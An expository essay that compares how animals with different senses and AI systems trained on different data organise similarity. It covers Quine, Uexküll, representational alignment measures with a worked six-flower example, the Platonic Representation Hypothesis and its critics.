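# What the diversity of animal senses implies about shared representations in AI systems

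## Similarity spaces and how agreement between them is measured

Animals differ in what they can sense, and so do AI systems. Bats navigate by echoes, while ticks respond to warmth. One neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights to fit data) may have learned only from photographs and another only from text. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have both asked whether such different learners end up organising the world in similar ways. Some, including Huh, Cheung and colleagues in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), hold that the structure of the world pushes learners towards one common picture of it. Others hold that learners agree only as far as their senses, bodies, goals and data overlap.

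A honeybee's eye responds to ultraviolet light and hardly at all to red, while a person's eye does the reverse. Two yellow flowers that match in color for a person can differ sharply for a bee if the petals of one reflect ultraviolet and the petals of the other absorb it. Yet both observers can tell a flower from a leaf and find their way back to the same plant, so they seem to agree on much of what is there even though they disagree about which flowers look alike. If many animals with different senses agree in this way, AI systems with different sensors or training data might also come to share abstractions. These are summaries, such as "solid object" or "three", that drop detail and keep what is useful for prediction or action. Judging whether the animal evidence supports this expectation first requires defining agreement between two observers and measuring it.

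### Why learning needs a sense of resemblance

The classic argument that learning depends on resemblance comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. His *Natural Kinds* (1969) starts from two puzzles about induction, the step from past cases to new ones. In Carl Hempel's puzzle, if each black raven supports the law that all ravens are black, then a green leaf should support it too, because the law is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens" and the leaf is a non-black non-raven. Nelson Goodman's puzzle uses the invented word "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain future date and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue.

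Logic does not settle either case. Quine's answer was that people generalise over kinds, that ravens and green things form kinds while non-ravens and grue things do not, and that people have an "innate flair" for telling which is which. In his example, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. The animal must treat some stimuli as more alike than others before any training starts, because otherwise every new stimulus would resemble the old one equally and no habit could form. A *similarity space* represents this as an arrangement in which the distance between two things stands for how different an animal or a model treats them as being.

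Quine gave a Darwinian explanation for why an inborn sense of similarity should suit the outside world. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he counted this sense among man's "animal endowments" and presumed that, so far as it fits the regularities of nature, natural selection produced it. Creatures that grouped poisonous berries with wholesome ones left fewer descendants. He did not think the result was a faithful map of nature. Colour matters a great deal in human similarity judgements because it helped people's ancestors choose food, but it has little use in physics. The inborn standards also change and multiply as a person grows up, and the standards of a mature science differ greatly from them.

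Late in his career, Quine took up a version of the problem that is closer to the case of the bee. Two people see a rabbit from different angles and both say "rabbit". Their nerve endings do not correspond one to one, so they share only the animal in front of them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he explained the match by a "preestablished harmony" of similarity standards. When two events produce similar neural input in one person, they tend to do so in the other, because natural selection shaped the standards of their common ancestors. *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism* (Hubálek, 2025) quotes a private note in which Quine wrote that natural selection dissolves "disparateness of neural input into a like output".

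The explanation works well for two people but less well for a person and a bee. Quine held that a species carries its standards of similarity largely in its genes, and a bee and a person do not have those genes in common. The ancestors of bees also had to predict well, but they had to predict nectar and spiders, and a similarity space that serves that way of life need not serve another. So the argument gives a reason why each animal's similarity space works for that animal, but it does not establish whether only one such space would work.

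### Two objections to talk of similarity

Goodman thought the notion of similarity was close to empty, because any two things share some property and so everything is similar to everything else. In *On sensory similarities*, Spence and Di Stefano give the example of a tomato, which resembles a Ferrari in being red and a tennis ball in being round. The objection applies to a bare statement that two things are alike, but it is much weaker against a particular observer's comparison of three things. Whether a bee treats flower A as more similar to B than to C is a matter of fact, which an experimenter can test by rewarding the bee at A and watching where it goes next. Quine makes the same point in his note in Hubálek: "Relative similarity is what is objective; not natural kinds."

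The other objection concerns comparison across senses. Hermann von Helmholtz held in 1878 that one cannot sensibly ask whether sweet is more like red or more like blue. The psychologist Lawrence Marks disagreed, and thought that low notes on a bassoon really do resemble dark colours. Spence and Di Stefano regard the dispute as open. The measures described below do not depend on it, because they do not require comparing a bee's sensation of a flower directly with a person's. Instead, one finds the distances among the same set of flowers for the bee and for the person, then compares the two sets of distances.

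The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) used the word *Umwelt* (plural *Umwelten*) for the world of a particular creature. *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* (Feiten, 2022) distinguishes two uses of the word. In the study of behaviour, an Umwelt is the set of features that a species' capacities for sensing and acting select from its surroundings. In Uexküll's more speculative writing, it is the stream of experience itself, which he thought no outside observer could reach. The first use matters here because it lends itself to measurement. It covers the part of the world that an organism can sense, act on and care about. Action is as much a part of it as sensation. For Uexküll, an animal perceives an object directly as something it can do something with.

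### Representations and alignment

A *representation*, in the definition that Huh and colleagues use, is a function *f* that assigns to each input a vector, that is, a list of numbers. For a neural network the list can be the activity of all the units in one layer when a photograph goes in. For a brain it can be the firing rates of the cells from which a researcher records. The numbers mean little one at a time. What matters for the present purpose is the table of similarities that they produce, which mathematicians call a kernel:

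$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If all vectors have length one, a larger inner product means a smaller distance. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which two systems have the same similarity structure over the same items. The two systems' lists may have quite different numbers of entries, because only the tables are compared.

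"The same items" needs explaining when the systems have different inputs, because a vision model cannot process a caption and a language model without image input cannot process a photograph. Huh and colleagues therefore used pictures from Wikipedia paired with their captions. The researcher takes the similarity of picture *i* to picture *j* from the vision model and the similarity of caption *i* to caption *j* from the language model, then compares the two tables. The bee and the person don't need such pairs because both can see the same flower.

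Pairing cannot create information that one side never had. Huh and colleagues point out that touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, and they count this as an important limitation of their hypothesis. Similarly, a language model cannot learn a car's colour from a caption that leaves it out.

A network has a representation at every layer, so researchers must also choose which ones to compare. They usually extract all layers from both models and report the score for the pair that agrees best, a protocol that *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) adopts from Huh and colleagues. Taking the best of many pairs raises the score somewhat, so it is best read as the most favourable figure for those two models.

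### Three measures

The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the simplest to picture. Choose a whole number *k*. For every item, list its *k* nearest neighbours in system *a* and its *k* nearest neighbours in system *b*, leaving out the item itself, and work out what share of the two lists is common. Then average over all *n* items:

$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^a(i) \cap N_k^b(i)|}{k}$$

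Here *N* with the superscript *a* is the set of neighbours in system *a*, and the vertical bars give the number of neighbours the two sets share. A score of 1 means every item has the same *k* neighbours in both systems, and 0 means no item has any of the same neighbours in both.

The score can only be interpreted alongside *k*, the number of neighbours compared, and *n*, the number of items in the collection. Koepke and colleagues explain that unrelated systems share about *k*/*n* of their neighbours by chance, on average. With 10 neighbours, that gives a score of roughly 0.01 for 1,024 items and 0.00001 for a million. If *k* is large enough to include the whole collection, both lists contain every item and the score is 1, however different the systems are.

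*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. The researcher measures the distance between every pair of items in one system, does the same for the other, and correlates the two lists of distances. A correlation of 1 means the distances rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Many researchers correlate the ranks of the distances instead, which makes the result less sensitive to a few very large distances.

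*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares the kernels of two systems. It first centres both tables, which removes the effect of where each system's zero point lies. It then multiplies matching entries, adds up the products, and divides by the overall size of the two tables, which gives a score between 0 and 1. Rotating all of a system's vectors, or stretching them by the same factor, leaves the score unchanged. Large entries contribute most to the sum, so the score depends mainly on the largest directions of variation that the two systems share.

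### An example with six flowers

These measures can give very different verdicts on the same two observers. Suppose there are three yellow flowers, A1 to A3, and three blue ones, B1 to B3, and that each observer arranges all six along a single line:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer X | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Observer Y | 0 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 13 | 11 |

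At *k* = 1, the mutual nearest-neighbour score compares only each flower's nearest neighbour. For X, the flower nearest to A1 is A2, the one nearest to A2 is A1, and the one nearest to A3 is A2. For Y, the nearest flowers are A3, A3 and A1 respectively. None of these match, and the blue flowers follow the same pattern, so the score is 0, below the 0.2 that random picking would give on average.

For both observers, the two flowers nearest to any yellow flower are the other two yellow ones, and likewise for blue. The score with two neighbours (*k* = 2) is therefore 1, even though X and Y have not changed.

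RSA gives the two observers a high agreement score. Six flowers make 15 pairs. For both observers, the six distances within a colour run from 1 to 3 and the nine distances between colours run from 7 to 13. The two lists of 15 distances correlate at about 0.88 (about 0.73 with ranks), and CKA is higher, at about 0.90. Within the yellow group, however, X puts A1 and A2 closest together and A1 and A3 furthest apart, and Y does the opposite. Over the six distances within colours, the correlation is exactly −1. The agreement comes entirely from the wide gap between yellow and blue, which is large enough to hide this complete reversal.

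Researchers describe this as a difference between *coarse structure*, meaning which broad groups items fall into, and *fine structure*, meaning how items are ordered within a group. X and Y share the coarse structure but differ in the fine structure. Real models can differ in much the same way. In an illustration from Koepke and colleagues, a vision model matches a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model, just as reasonably, matches the photograph's caption with a caption about the same model of car in any pose.

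Whether a given *k* measures coarse or fine structure depends on the number of items. With six flowers, two neighbours cover a whole colour group. With 300 flowers of each colour, they would cover only a tiny part of one. Ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of a collection of 1,024 pictures, but only a thousandth of 1 per cent of a million. In the flower example, the score of 1 is enough to show that both observers separate yellow flowers from blue, but the score of 0 shows that they do not represent the flowers in the same way.

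### Same categories, same similarity space, same internal code

The claim that two minds or models "represent the world in the same way" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Two observers have the same categories if they sort things into the same groups. X and Y pass this test. It is also the easiest test to run on an animal, because the animal only has to choose between two feeders or two levers.

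Having the same similarity space is a stronger condition because distances must agree within groups as well as between them, up to an overall change of scale. X and Y do not meet this condition. To establish this agreement in animals, an experimenter needs graded comparisons of many pairs of things, which a simple sorting task does not provide.

Two systems with the same internal code would have matching vectors, with the same number in the same place standing for the same thing. Suppose an observer Z puts the six flowers at 13, 12, 10, 3, 2 and 0, which is X's line reversed. Every distance is the same, so all three measures give a perfect 1 for X and Z, although no flower has the same position for both. A mechanism built to read X's numbers would misread Z's yellow flowers as blue. Alignment scores are designed not to depend on the code, so they cannot show that two systems share one. Model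 stitching, which Huh and colleagues describe, is a more direct test. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned link and check whether the hybrid still works. Even if it does, this shows only that the codes match after the link has translated between them.

Two systems with the same code have the same similarity space, and two systems with the same similarity space will form the same groups if they draw the boundaries by the same rule. Neither inference works in reverse, even when both systems perform well. Koepke and colleagues point to two studies from 2025 in which networks agreed in function while their internal representations were not aligned. If a bee and a child sort the same shapes into the same two piles, the experimenter has learned something about their categories, but would need further experiments to learn anything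 about the distances between shapes within each pile.

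## The case that the structure of the world drives convergence

A photograph of a car is a grid of pixels and a sentence about the same car is a string of letters, but both depend on the car. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis rests on that dependence. Huh and colleagues treat images and text as projections of one underlying reality, and they claim that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of it. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall, as networks see only their training data. If the best way to predict shadows is to model the objects that cast them, then networks that predict well should end up with similar models, whichever shadows they learned from.

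### The Anna Karenina scenario

Machine-learning researchers use the phrase "Anna Karenina scenario" for the possibility that all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. The name comes from Tolstoy's remark at the start of the novel that happy families are all alike while every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. The Platonic hypothesis adds that this common representation reflects reality. The scenario alone leaves room for other explanations of the resemblance, such as similar training sets.

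Huh and colleagues tested whether more capable vision networks represent images more similarly. They counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each of 78 networks solved, counting a task as solved if the network reached at least 80 per cent of the best network's score. Then they compared the networks' ten nearest neighbours for each of 1,000 photographs of places. Networks that solved many tasks agreed with one another much more closely than networks that solved few. However, some networks had been trained only on synthetic images, so the networks differed in training data as well as performance. Vision and language models also agreed more as the language models improved, although Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, attribute part of that trend to the way similarity scores rise with model size.

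### How training could narrow the options

Training selects one function from the set $\mathcal{F}$ of all functions that a given network could compute. It looks for the one with the lowest average error $\mathcal{L}$ on the data, plus a penalty $\mathcal{R}$ that favours simple functions:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{dataset}}[\mathcal{L}(f,x)] + \mathcal{R}(f)$$

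Huh and colleagues find a pressure towards convergence in each part of this formula. The error term becomes harder to minimise as data and tasks accumulate, because fewer representations work for all of them. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can use many different representations, but most of them will fail if it must also judge distances and recognise materials. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text involves many tasks, because the text may be about anything.

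The size of $\mathcal{F}$ also affects convergence. Two small networks may miss the best representation in different ways, whereas two large ones are more likely to reach it. But size alone could also make networks diverge, since a network with a billion parameters can fit the same data in many elaborate ways. The penalty counteracts this by favoring simple fits. Deep networks tend towards such fits even when their designers add no explicit penalty, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen as networks grow.

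The argument from size presupposes that a single best representation exists. If several very different representations do equally well, larger networks could settle on different ones. Convergence on reality also requires data that cover reality well, because the formula measures error on a dataset. Huh and colleagues expect larger and more varied datasets to provide that coverage. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, add that the three pressures explain why agreement between networks might grow, but not why networks trained on pictures and networks trained on words should share any structure to begin with. Huh and colleagues offer a mathematical argument to explain that shared structure.

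### From co-occurrence to a common kernel

The argument concerns an idealised world that is a sequence of discrete events, $z_1$ to $z_T$, which follow an unknown probability distribution. A sensor turns each event into an observation, such as a picture or a sound. The sensor is deterministic and one-to-one, meaning that an event always produces the same observation and no other event produces it, so no information is lost.

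Some events tend to happen close together. Let $P_{\text{coor}}(x_a, x_b)$ be the probability that observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ fall within some fixed window of time. Their *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, compares this probability with what chance would give:

$$K_{\text{PMI}}(x_a, x_b) = \log \frac{P_{\text{coor}}(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}$$

Suppose lightning accounts for 1 per cent of observations and thunder for 2 per cent. If they were unrelated, 0.02 per cent of nearby pairs would combine the two. If the actual figure is 0.1 per cent, five times higher, their PMI is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6. A PMI of zero means two observations occur together as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means they occur together less often.

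Now train a network on the sensor's output by *contrastive learning*. The network receives pairs of observations and learns to distinguish pairs that occurred close together from pairs that a program put together at random. It gives each observation a vector and uses the inner product of two vectors as its score for the pair. The best possible score is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is genuine. Those odds depend on how often the two observations really occur together and on the share of genuine pairs in the training set, and the second factor only adds a constant, $c$. At its best, then, the network has this kernel $K$:

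$$K(x_a, x_b) = c + K_{\text{PMI}}(x_a, x_b)$$

In another common version of the training, the added term doesn't vary with $x_a$, because swapping $x_a$ and $x_b$ changes neither the inner product nor the PMI. So a perfectly trained network has a kernel that equals the table of PMI values plus a constant.

The last step brings in a second sensor. Because a camera gives each event its own picture and a microphone gives each event its own sound, counting pictures that occur together gives the same totals as counting sounds or counting the events themselves:

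$$K_{\text{PMI}}(x_a, x_b) = K_{\text{PMI}}(z_a, z_b) = K_{\text{PMI}}(y_a, y_b)$$

A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on sounds therefore end up with the same kernel, apart from the constant.

### What the argument assumes

The proof assumes a world of discrete events, two sensors that record events with the same statistics, unlimited data, flawless optimisation and a contrastive training method. It also assumes that some set of vectors can reproduce the world's PMI table exactly, which is not true of every table because inner products can produce only some of them. Huh and colleagues prove that this is possible in a sufficiently "smooth" world. In their example of such a world, different events never occur together more often than chance, and their PMI values all lie within a narrow range. Each event must also recur near itself often enough that its PMI with itself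 exceeds the lowest value in the table by at least the width of that range multiplied by the number of distinct events. Lightning and thunder, which occur together at five times the chance rate, violate the first of these conditions. The conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so richer worlds may still allow an exact match, but this proof does not cover them.

The assumption of one-to-one sensors is the hardest to accept for animals. Suppose that red and blue balls are equally common, and that red balls turn up near a hot stove at three times the chance rate while blue balls do so at the chance rate. A learner with a camera records a PMI with the stove of about 1.1 for red balls and 0 for blue ones. A learner with only a sense of touch cannot distinguish the colours. It records one kind of ball, which turns up near the stove at twice the chance rate, for a PMI of about 0.7, and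 more data would not make the two learners' values agree.

Huh and colleagues accept this limit. They doubt that language can convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can express a belief in freedom of speech. For such cases they suggest a weaker hypothesis, in which a representation with less information aligns with a richer one only up to a cap. The cap depends on how much information the two signals share and on the capacity of each model. They leave open whether the cap matters much in practice. If a bee and a person receive very different information about petals, the weaker hypothesis allows their representations of petals to stay different indefinitely.

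### The colour test

Huh and colleagues tested the argument on real data by checking whether co-occurrence in images and in text leads to the same arrangement of colours. For the images, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from a standard collection of small photographs. They calculated the PMI of every pair of colours and treated a high PMI as a short distance. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the colours in three dimensions so that the distances between them matched the PMI-based distances as closely as possible.

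For the text, Huh and colleagues put each of 20 colour words into three plain sentences, such as "This color is" followed by the word. Two language models trained on text alone turned the sentences into vectors, and the distances between those vectors made up the second table. The researchers then rotated, shifted, rescaled and where necessary mirrored each arrangement of colours to compare it with CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look about equally different to people. The arrangements from pixels and from words both roughly resembled the one in CIELAB.

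This result is striking for the language models, which had never processed an image, but less surprising for the pixels. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface and differ only slightly in shade, so similar colours often occur side by side. Both sources also reflect human colour vision. Cameras have filters for red, green and blue because human eyes respond to those three ranges, and people with such eyes coined the colour words. A bee's arrangement of the same flowers would have to account for ultraviolet, which neither source records. The test shows that co-occurrence can carry a similarity space from one modality to another, but not whether the order of the colours comes from the world or from the human eye.

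### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar expectation from physics. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but one needs only the air's volume, energy and number of molecules to predict how it will push on its container. Collisions magnify any small uncertainty about the molecules until their starting arrangement no longer helps with prediction and only conserved quantities remain useful. Similarly, a gear's angle of rotation is all one needs to know about its atoms to predict how the other gears in a gearbox will turn.

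Let $X$ be the detailed state of a system, $Y$ the state of something far away in space or time, and $f(X)$ a short summary of $X$. The summary is a good abstraction if

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

Given the summary, the remaining details do not help predict $Y$, because noise along the way has wiped out their influence.

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* combines three claims about such summaries:

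- For most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- These summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language, such as "tree" or "car".
- Many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, learn and use approximately the same summaries.

The last claim concerns what happens inside the learner, so showing that two systems make the same predictions is not enough to confirm it. Wentworth began with the first claim. He simulated networks of randomly linked variables, compared distant regions of 110 variables each, and found that the information connecting them had only about three to ten dimensions, depending on how one counts. This supports the first claim in a simple setting, but it does not test the second, because people have no everyday concepts for parts of a random network.

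The strong version of the hypothesis holds that each part of the world has one correct set of summaries, which every capable mind will find. The weaker version holds that there are only a limited number of useful summaries, and minds choose among them according to their needs and experience. A person from the tropics may have no concept of snow but will quickly recognise snow as a distinct kind of thing when they first see it. Wentworth expects the options to be discrete. One mind may have the concept "tree" and another may lack it, but he does not expect two minds' concepts of trees to differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

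Traditional Polynesian navigation counts against the strong version. Navigators picture a reference island, which may be imaginary, off to one side of their route and follow its changing position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook the island for an emergency refuge, while the navigators had great difficulty with the bird's-eye charts that Western sailors use. Both methods guide boats across the same ocean. The weaker version can treat them as two options from a short list, but then it no longer predicts that any particular pair of minds will share an abstraction. The options also may not be discrete. If a mind has to discard even some of the information that matters far away, what it keeps will depend on its needs, so small differences in needs could produce small differences in concepts.

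Natural abstractions have one advantage over the PMI argument because they do not require one-to-one sensors. Two senses can each lose a lot of information and still yield the same summary, provided that the information in the summary reaches both.

### Dimensions that networks share with brains

If the world offers such summaries, they should turn up in learners with very different designs. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, searched for them in vision networks and human brains. They broke each network's activity into principal components, independent directions along which its responses to images vary, and obtained more than 200,000 dimensions in total. They scored each dimension's universality by how accurately other networks' activity could predict it, from near 0 for a dimension that belongs to a single network to near 1 for one that most other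 networks predict well. They then measured how well brain activity predicted the same dimensions, using scans of eight people who had all viewed the same 872 photographs.

Chen and Bonner ran this comparison on 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, on 19 with different architectures, and on nine with the same architecture but different tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles and detecting how far an image had been rotated. In all three groups, most dimensions were peculiar to one network and absent from the brain, but a few scored highly on both universality and similarity to the brain. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.61 to 0.68. It fell to between 0.29 and 0.40 when they controlled for the fact that universal dimensions also tend to vary the most.

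Untrained networks, which served as a control, also shared dimensions, but these captured features such as broad gradients of brightness and resembled brain activity much less. In the late layers of trained networks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs by content, with clusters for animals, food, sports and people. Their similarity structure correlated at 0.37 with that of written captions, compared with 0.05 for the untrained networks and 0.00 for the least universal dimensions. Chen and Bonner could also keep only a network's five or ten most universal dimensions without reducing its RSA score against the visual cortex.

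One explanation Chen and Bonner consider is that networks and brains both recover the real factors that generate a scene, such as its objects, materials and lighting. A contributor to the forum LessWrong, in a post also titled *universal dimensions of visual representation*, called the result some of the strongest evidence so far for natural abstractions. However, the networks within each main comparison were trained on similar images. In a preliminary check, Chen and Bonner found shared dimensions even among networks trained on different sets of photographs, including one of faces, but they ask for more work on how the choice of images affects the result. They also warn that universality depends on which networks are compared. For example, if researchers trained every network to count red pixels, that feature would score as universal.

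A larger study, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), measured how much 162 vision models share. It described each model by 50 dimensions, derived from the similarities among 22,248 pictures of objects. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect recurrence across models, the most universal dimension scored 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model scored about 0.84, so even that dimension fell well short of the highest recurrence the method could detect. Human raters could interpret nearly all of the highly universal dimensions, most of which reflected the kind of object rather than its appearance. The raters found no clear pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions.

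Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted the activity of cells in a macaque's visual cortex and people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures. Yet the dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to that model's similarity space as the universal ones did. Vision models therefore seem to share a set of broad, meaningful distinctions, but Mahner and colleagues call the convergence "far from complete". People and macaques both see with fairly similar eyes, so neither study tests whether the shared distinctions would hold for a different sense.

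### How this view reads the animal evidence

On this view, animals with different senses are like prisoners watching different shadows of the same objects. A bat locates a tree trunk by echoes, and a person locates it by light. The trunk's position, size and solidity affect both signals, while its colour affects only the light. The view therefore predicts that bats and people will represent objects, places and perhaps quantities similarly, and that they will differ on properties that only one of them can sense. In terms of the flower example, they should share more of the coarse structure than of the fine structure.

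This would fill the gap in Quine's account of similarity, because a shared world could produce a match between a person and a bee even where shared ancestry does not.

Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that must perform well on many tasks, and accept that a specialist may do better with a shortcut that has little to do with reality. A tick needs to distinguish few things, so the pressure from many tasks hardly applies to it. This exemption is reasonable, but it makes the view harder to refute, because its defenders can classify any animal that doesn't share an abstraction as a specialist or as one whose senses receive too little information.

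### Whether a matching kernel shows contact with reality

*Reality and Practice* raises a philosophical objection that applies even if two kernels match. A kernel contains only relations among items, and the PMI argument ends with a statistic about which observations occur together, so nothing in the mathematics requires an ideal reality behind the data. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, the paper argues instead that pictures and words match because people use them together in shared practices, under physical constraints, and that those practices change over time.

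In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise a related problem about what an internal state represents, using an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state usually occurs when a dog is present but also occurs when a horse appears in poor light, correlation alone does not settle whether the state represents dogs, dogs and badly lit horses, or a certain pattern of light. Comparing kernels has the same problem, because it means comparing correlations. Many philosophers appeal to the state's function and say that it represents whatever it helps the animal respond to successfully. Landau and Keren think that training could give a network's states such functions, but showing this would require tracing how the rest of the network uses those states. Until someone does, they regard the evidence as compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large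 datasets develop similar useful structures.

Ramidi and Scharp accept common structure across modalities but reject the claim that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They offer dragons as a counterexample. In English text, "dragon" lies close to "serpent" and "monster". The corresponding Portuguese words are arranged in the same way, and so are pictures of the three creatures, even though dragons don't exist. The words "hot" and "cold" raise a different problem. After one hand has been in warm water and the other in cold, the same lukewarm water feels cold to the first and hot to the second, so these words may describe the perceiver more than the water.

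Huh and colleagues can account for the dragons because they allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, with no physical meaning required. People who write about dragons and draw them are part of the world, and they place dragons near serpents. But the reality that networks converge on then includes the habits of the people who produced the data. Agreement between a model of human pictures and a model of human text could come from those habits as easily as from the objects themselves. Bees and bats take no part in human writing or drawing, so if they group objects or quantities as such models do, human habits cannot be the whole explanation. Similar constraints on the animals and the models could still explain the match, which is how the main rivals of this view account for convergence.

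## The case that overlapping constraints drive convergence

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system's Umwelt determines its representations, and that two systems align to the extent that the constraints behind their Umwelten overlap. For an animal, these constraints include its surroundings, senses, means of acting, goals and energy supply. For a network, they include its architecture, training data and objective. Phillip Isola, who co-wrote *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world", but these models also share constraints that come from people, who took the photographs, wrote the text and designed the models.

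### Many optima instead of one

The disagreement shows up in the training formula from the previous section if each part carries a subscript *s* for the system that is learning:

$$f_s^* = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_s} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_s}[\mathcal{L}_s(f,x)] + \mathcal{R}_s(f)$$

The set of possible functions $\mathcal{F}_s$ depends on the system's brain or architecture, and the data $D_s$ depends on its senses and surroundings. The error $\mathcal{L}_s$ depends on its goals, and the penalty $\mathcal{R}_s$ depends on how much of a burden complexity is for it. Huh and colleagues expect these differences to matter less as systems become more capable, while Bosch and colleagues expect them to keep mattering, so that each system settles on a compromise suited to its circumstances.

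Sharp eyesight illustrates the compromise. People see fine detail only with the fovea, a small pit near the centre of the retina. Bosch and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need a brain about ten times larger to process everything in view at that acuity. More detail could also do harm, because a fast, blurry image is more useful to an animal fleeing a predator than a slow, precise one. Some hunters, by contrast, depend on high acuity. Similarly, a network that identifies dog breeds and a network that finds tumours learn different image features, and neither is a better model of the world.

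### Partial alignment and clusters

Bosch and colleagues call a representation *universally aligned* if all well-optimised systems share it, and *partially aligned* if only some of them do. Their hypothesis predicts mostly partial alignment. Two people may share broad distinctions, such as between faces and other objects, but represent individual faces differently, and a person and a fly should have less in common than two people do.

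If similar constraints produce similar representations, systems should cluster by the constraints they share. Bosch and colleagues suspect that existing studies have sampled only one cluster, which contains human brains and the networks people build. Vision networks learn from photographs of human surroundings, often with categories people have named, and many have a layered design that resembles the human visual system. If they are right, the dimensions that Chen and Bonner found in both networks and brains may be universal only within that cluster.

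Researchers could test this by looking for networks that fall outside the cluster. Bosch and colleagues propose training networks on neglected senses such as smell and echolocation, using less familiar architectures and objectives, and giving some networks bodies. They also propose comparing networks with other species. The idea of clusters would gain support if a network trained under mouse-like constraints matched mice better than people, and lose support if networks from all these conditions matched people equally well.

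The hypothesis still allows for convergence between very different creatures. Photoreceptors, the cells that respond to light, evolved several times independently. Bosch and colleagues also accept that echoes, light, touch and whiskers can all reveal a solid, impassable object, so every animal may share a few basic features. But they dispute how common and important such universal representations are.

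This is a sensible concession, but it brings the two views close together. Animals that move need to avoid collisions, and many species share that need because of the obstacles themselves. Bosch and colleagues similarly argue that language and vision models match because both must represent the same coarse causal structure to perform well. Huh and colleagues could accept that explanation. The remaining disagreement is over whether the shared part keeps growing as systems improve, and whether it extends to fine structure.

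### Differences as adaptations

In the strongest version of the Anna Karenina scenario, any difference between well-performing systems is error or noise. Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are too systematic for that. Other species have senses that people lack and that serve their ways of life. People also differ from one another, since learning to read or playing a lot of Pokémon in childhood can produce specialised areas in the visual cortex. Most conventionally trained vision networks rely heavily on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on overall shape. Networks that perform better at their tasks also do not always match the brain better.

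These examples show that not every difference is noise, but Huh and colleagues already allow for lasting differences between learners that receive different information. They can also explain the reliance on texture as a shortcut that works on a narrow set of tasks and should fade as the number of tasks grows. Their view would be harder to defend if two systems received the same information and both performed well on many tasks, yet differed in ways that helped each of them.

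Bosch and colleagues say little about the distant future that the Platonic hypothesis describes. They doubt that a bee with a larger brain and more data would acquire human representations. A huge model might contain every Umwelt at once, but they predict that only parts of it would match any one animal. They think such scenarios don't help explain the differences that exist now. The two hypotheses therefore partly concern different things, since the Platonic hypothesis describes a trend and theirs describes the systems available for study.

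The hypothesis that overlapping constraints drive convergence is also hard to refute. The list of possible constraints is long, and constraints that look different may still overlap "on a deeper structural level", so a defender can nearly always find some overlap to explain an unexpected match. Researchers can test the hypothesis only if they specify the constraints first and then predict which systems will align.

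### Abstractions compared to body shapes

Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs look alike although their ancestors did not. All three needed to move fast through water without wasting energy, and hydrodynamics favours a streamlined body. This is convergent evolution, the separate origin of similar traits in different lineages. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from 2026, applies the idea to minds, proposing that learners arrive at the same abstraction when they face similar pressures in similar environments and have few good solutions to choose from.

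The comparison also shows that such convergence can depend on a shared design. The shark's shape requires a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water without one, and their bodies are very different. Similarly, an abstraction may be useful and widespread among learners of one design but absent among learners of another.

Some of the pressures are nearly universal. All computation uses energy, so every learner benefits from compressing its data. A full physical description of an apple would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but a learner that treats the apple as one object often needs little more than its position and momentum. The post therefore predicts that almost any learner will represent objects in space. Arithmetic also compresses data, because someone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 does not have to learn it separately for sheep and for coins.

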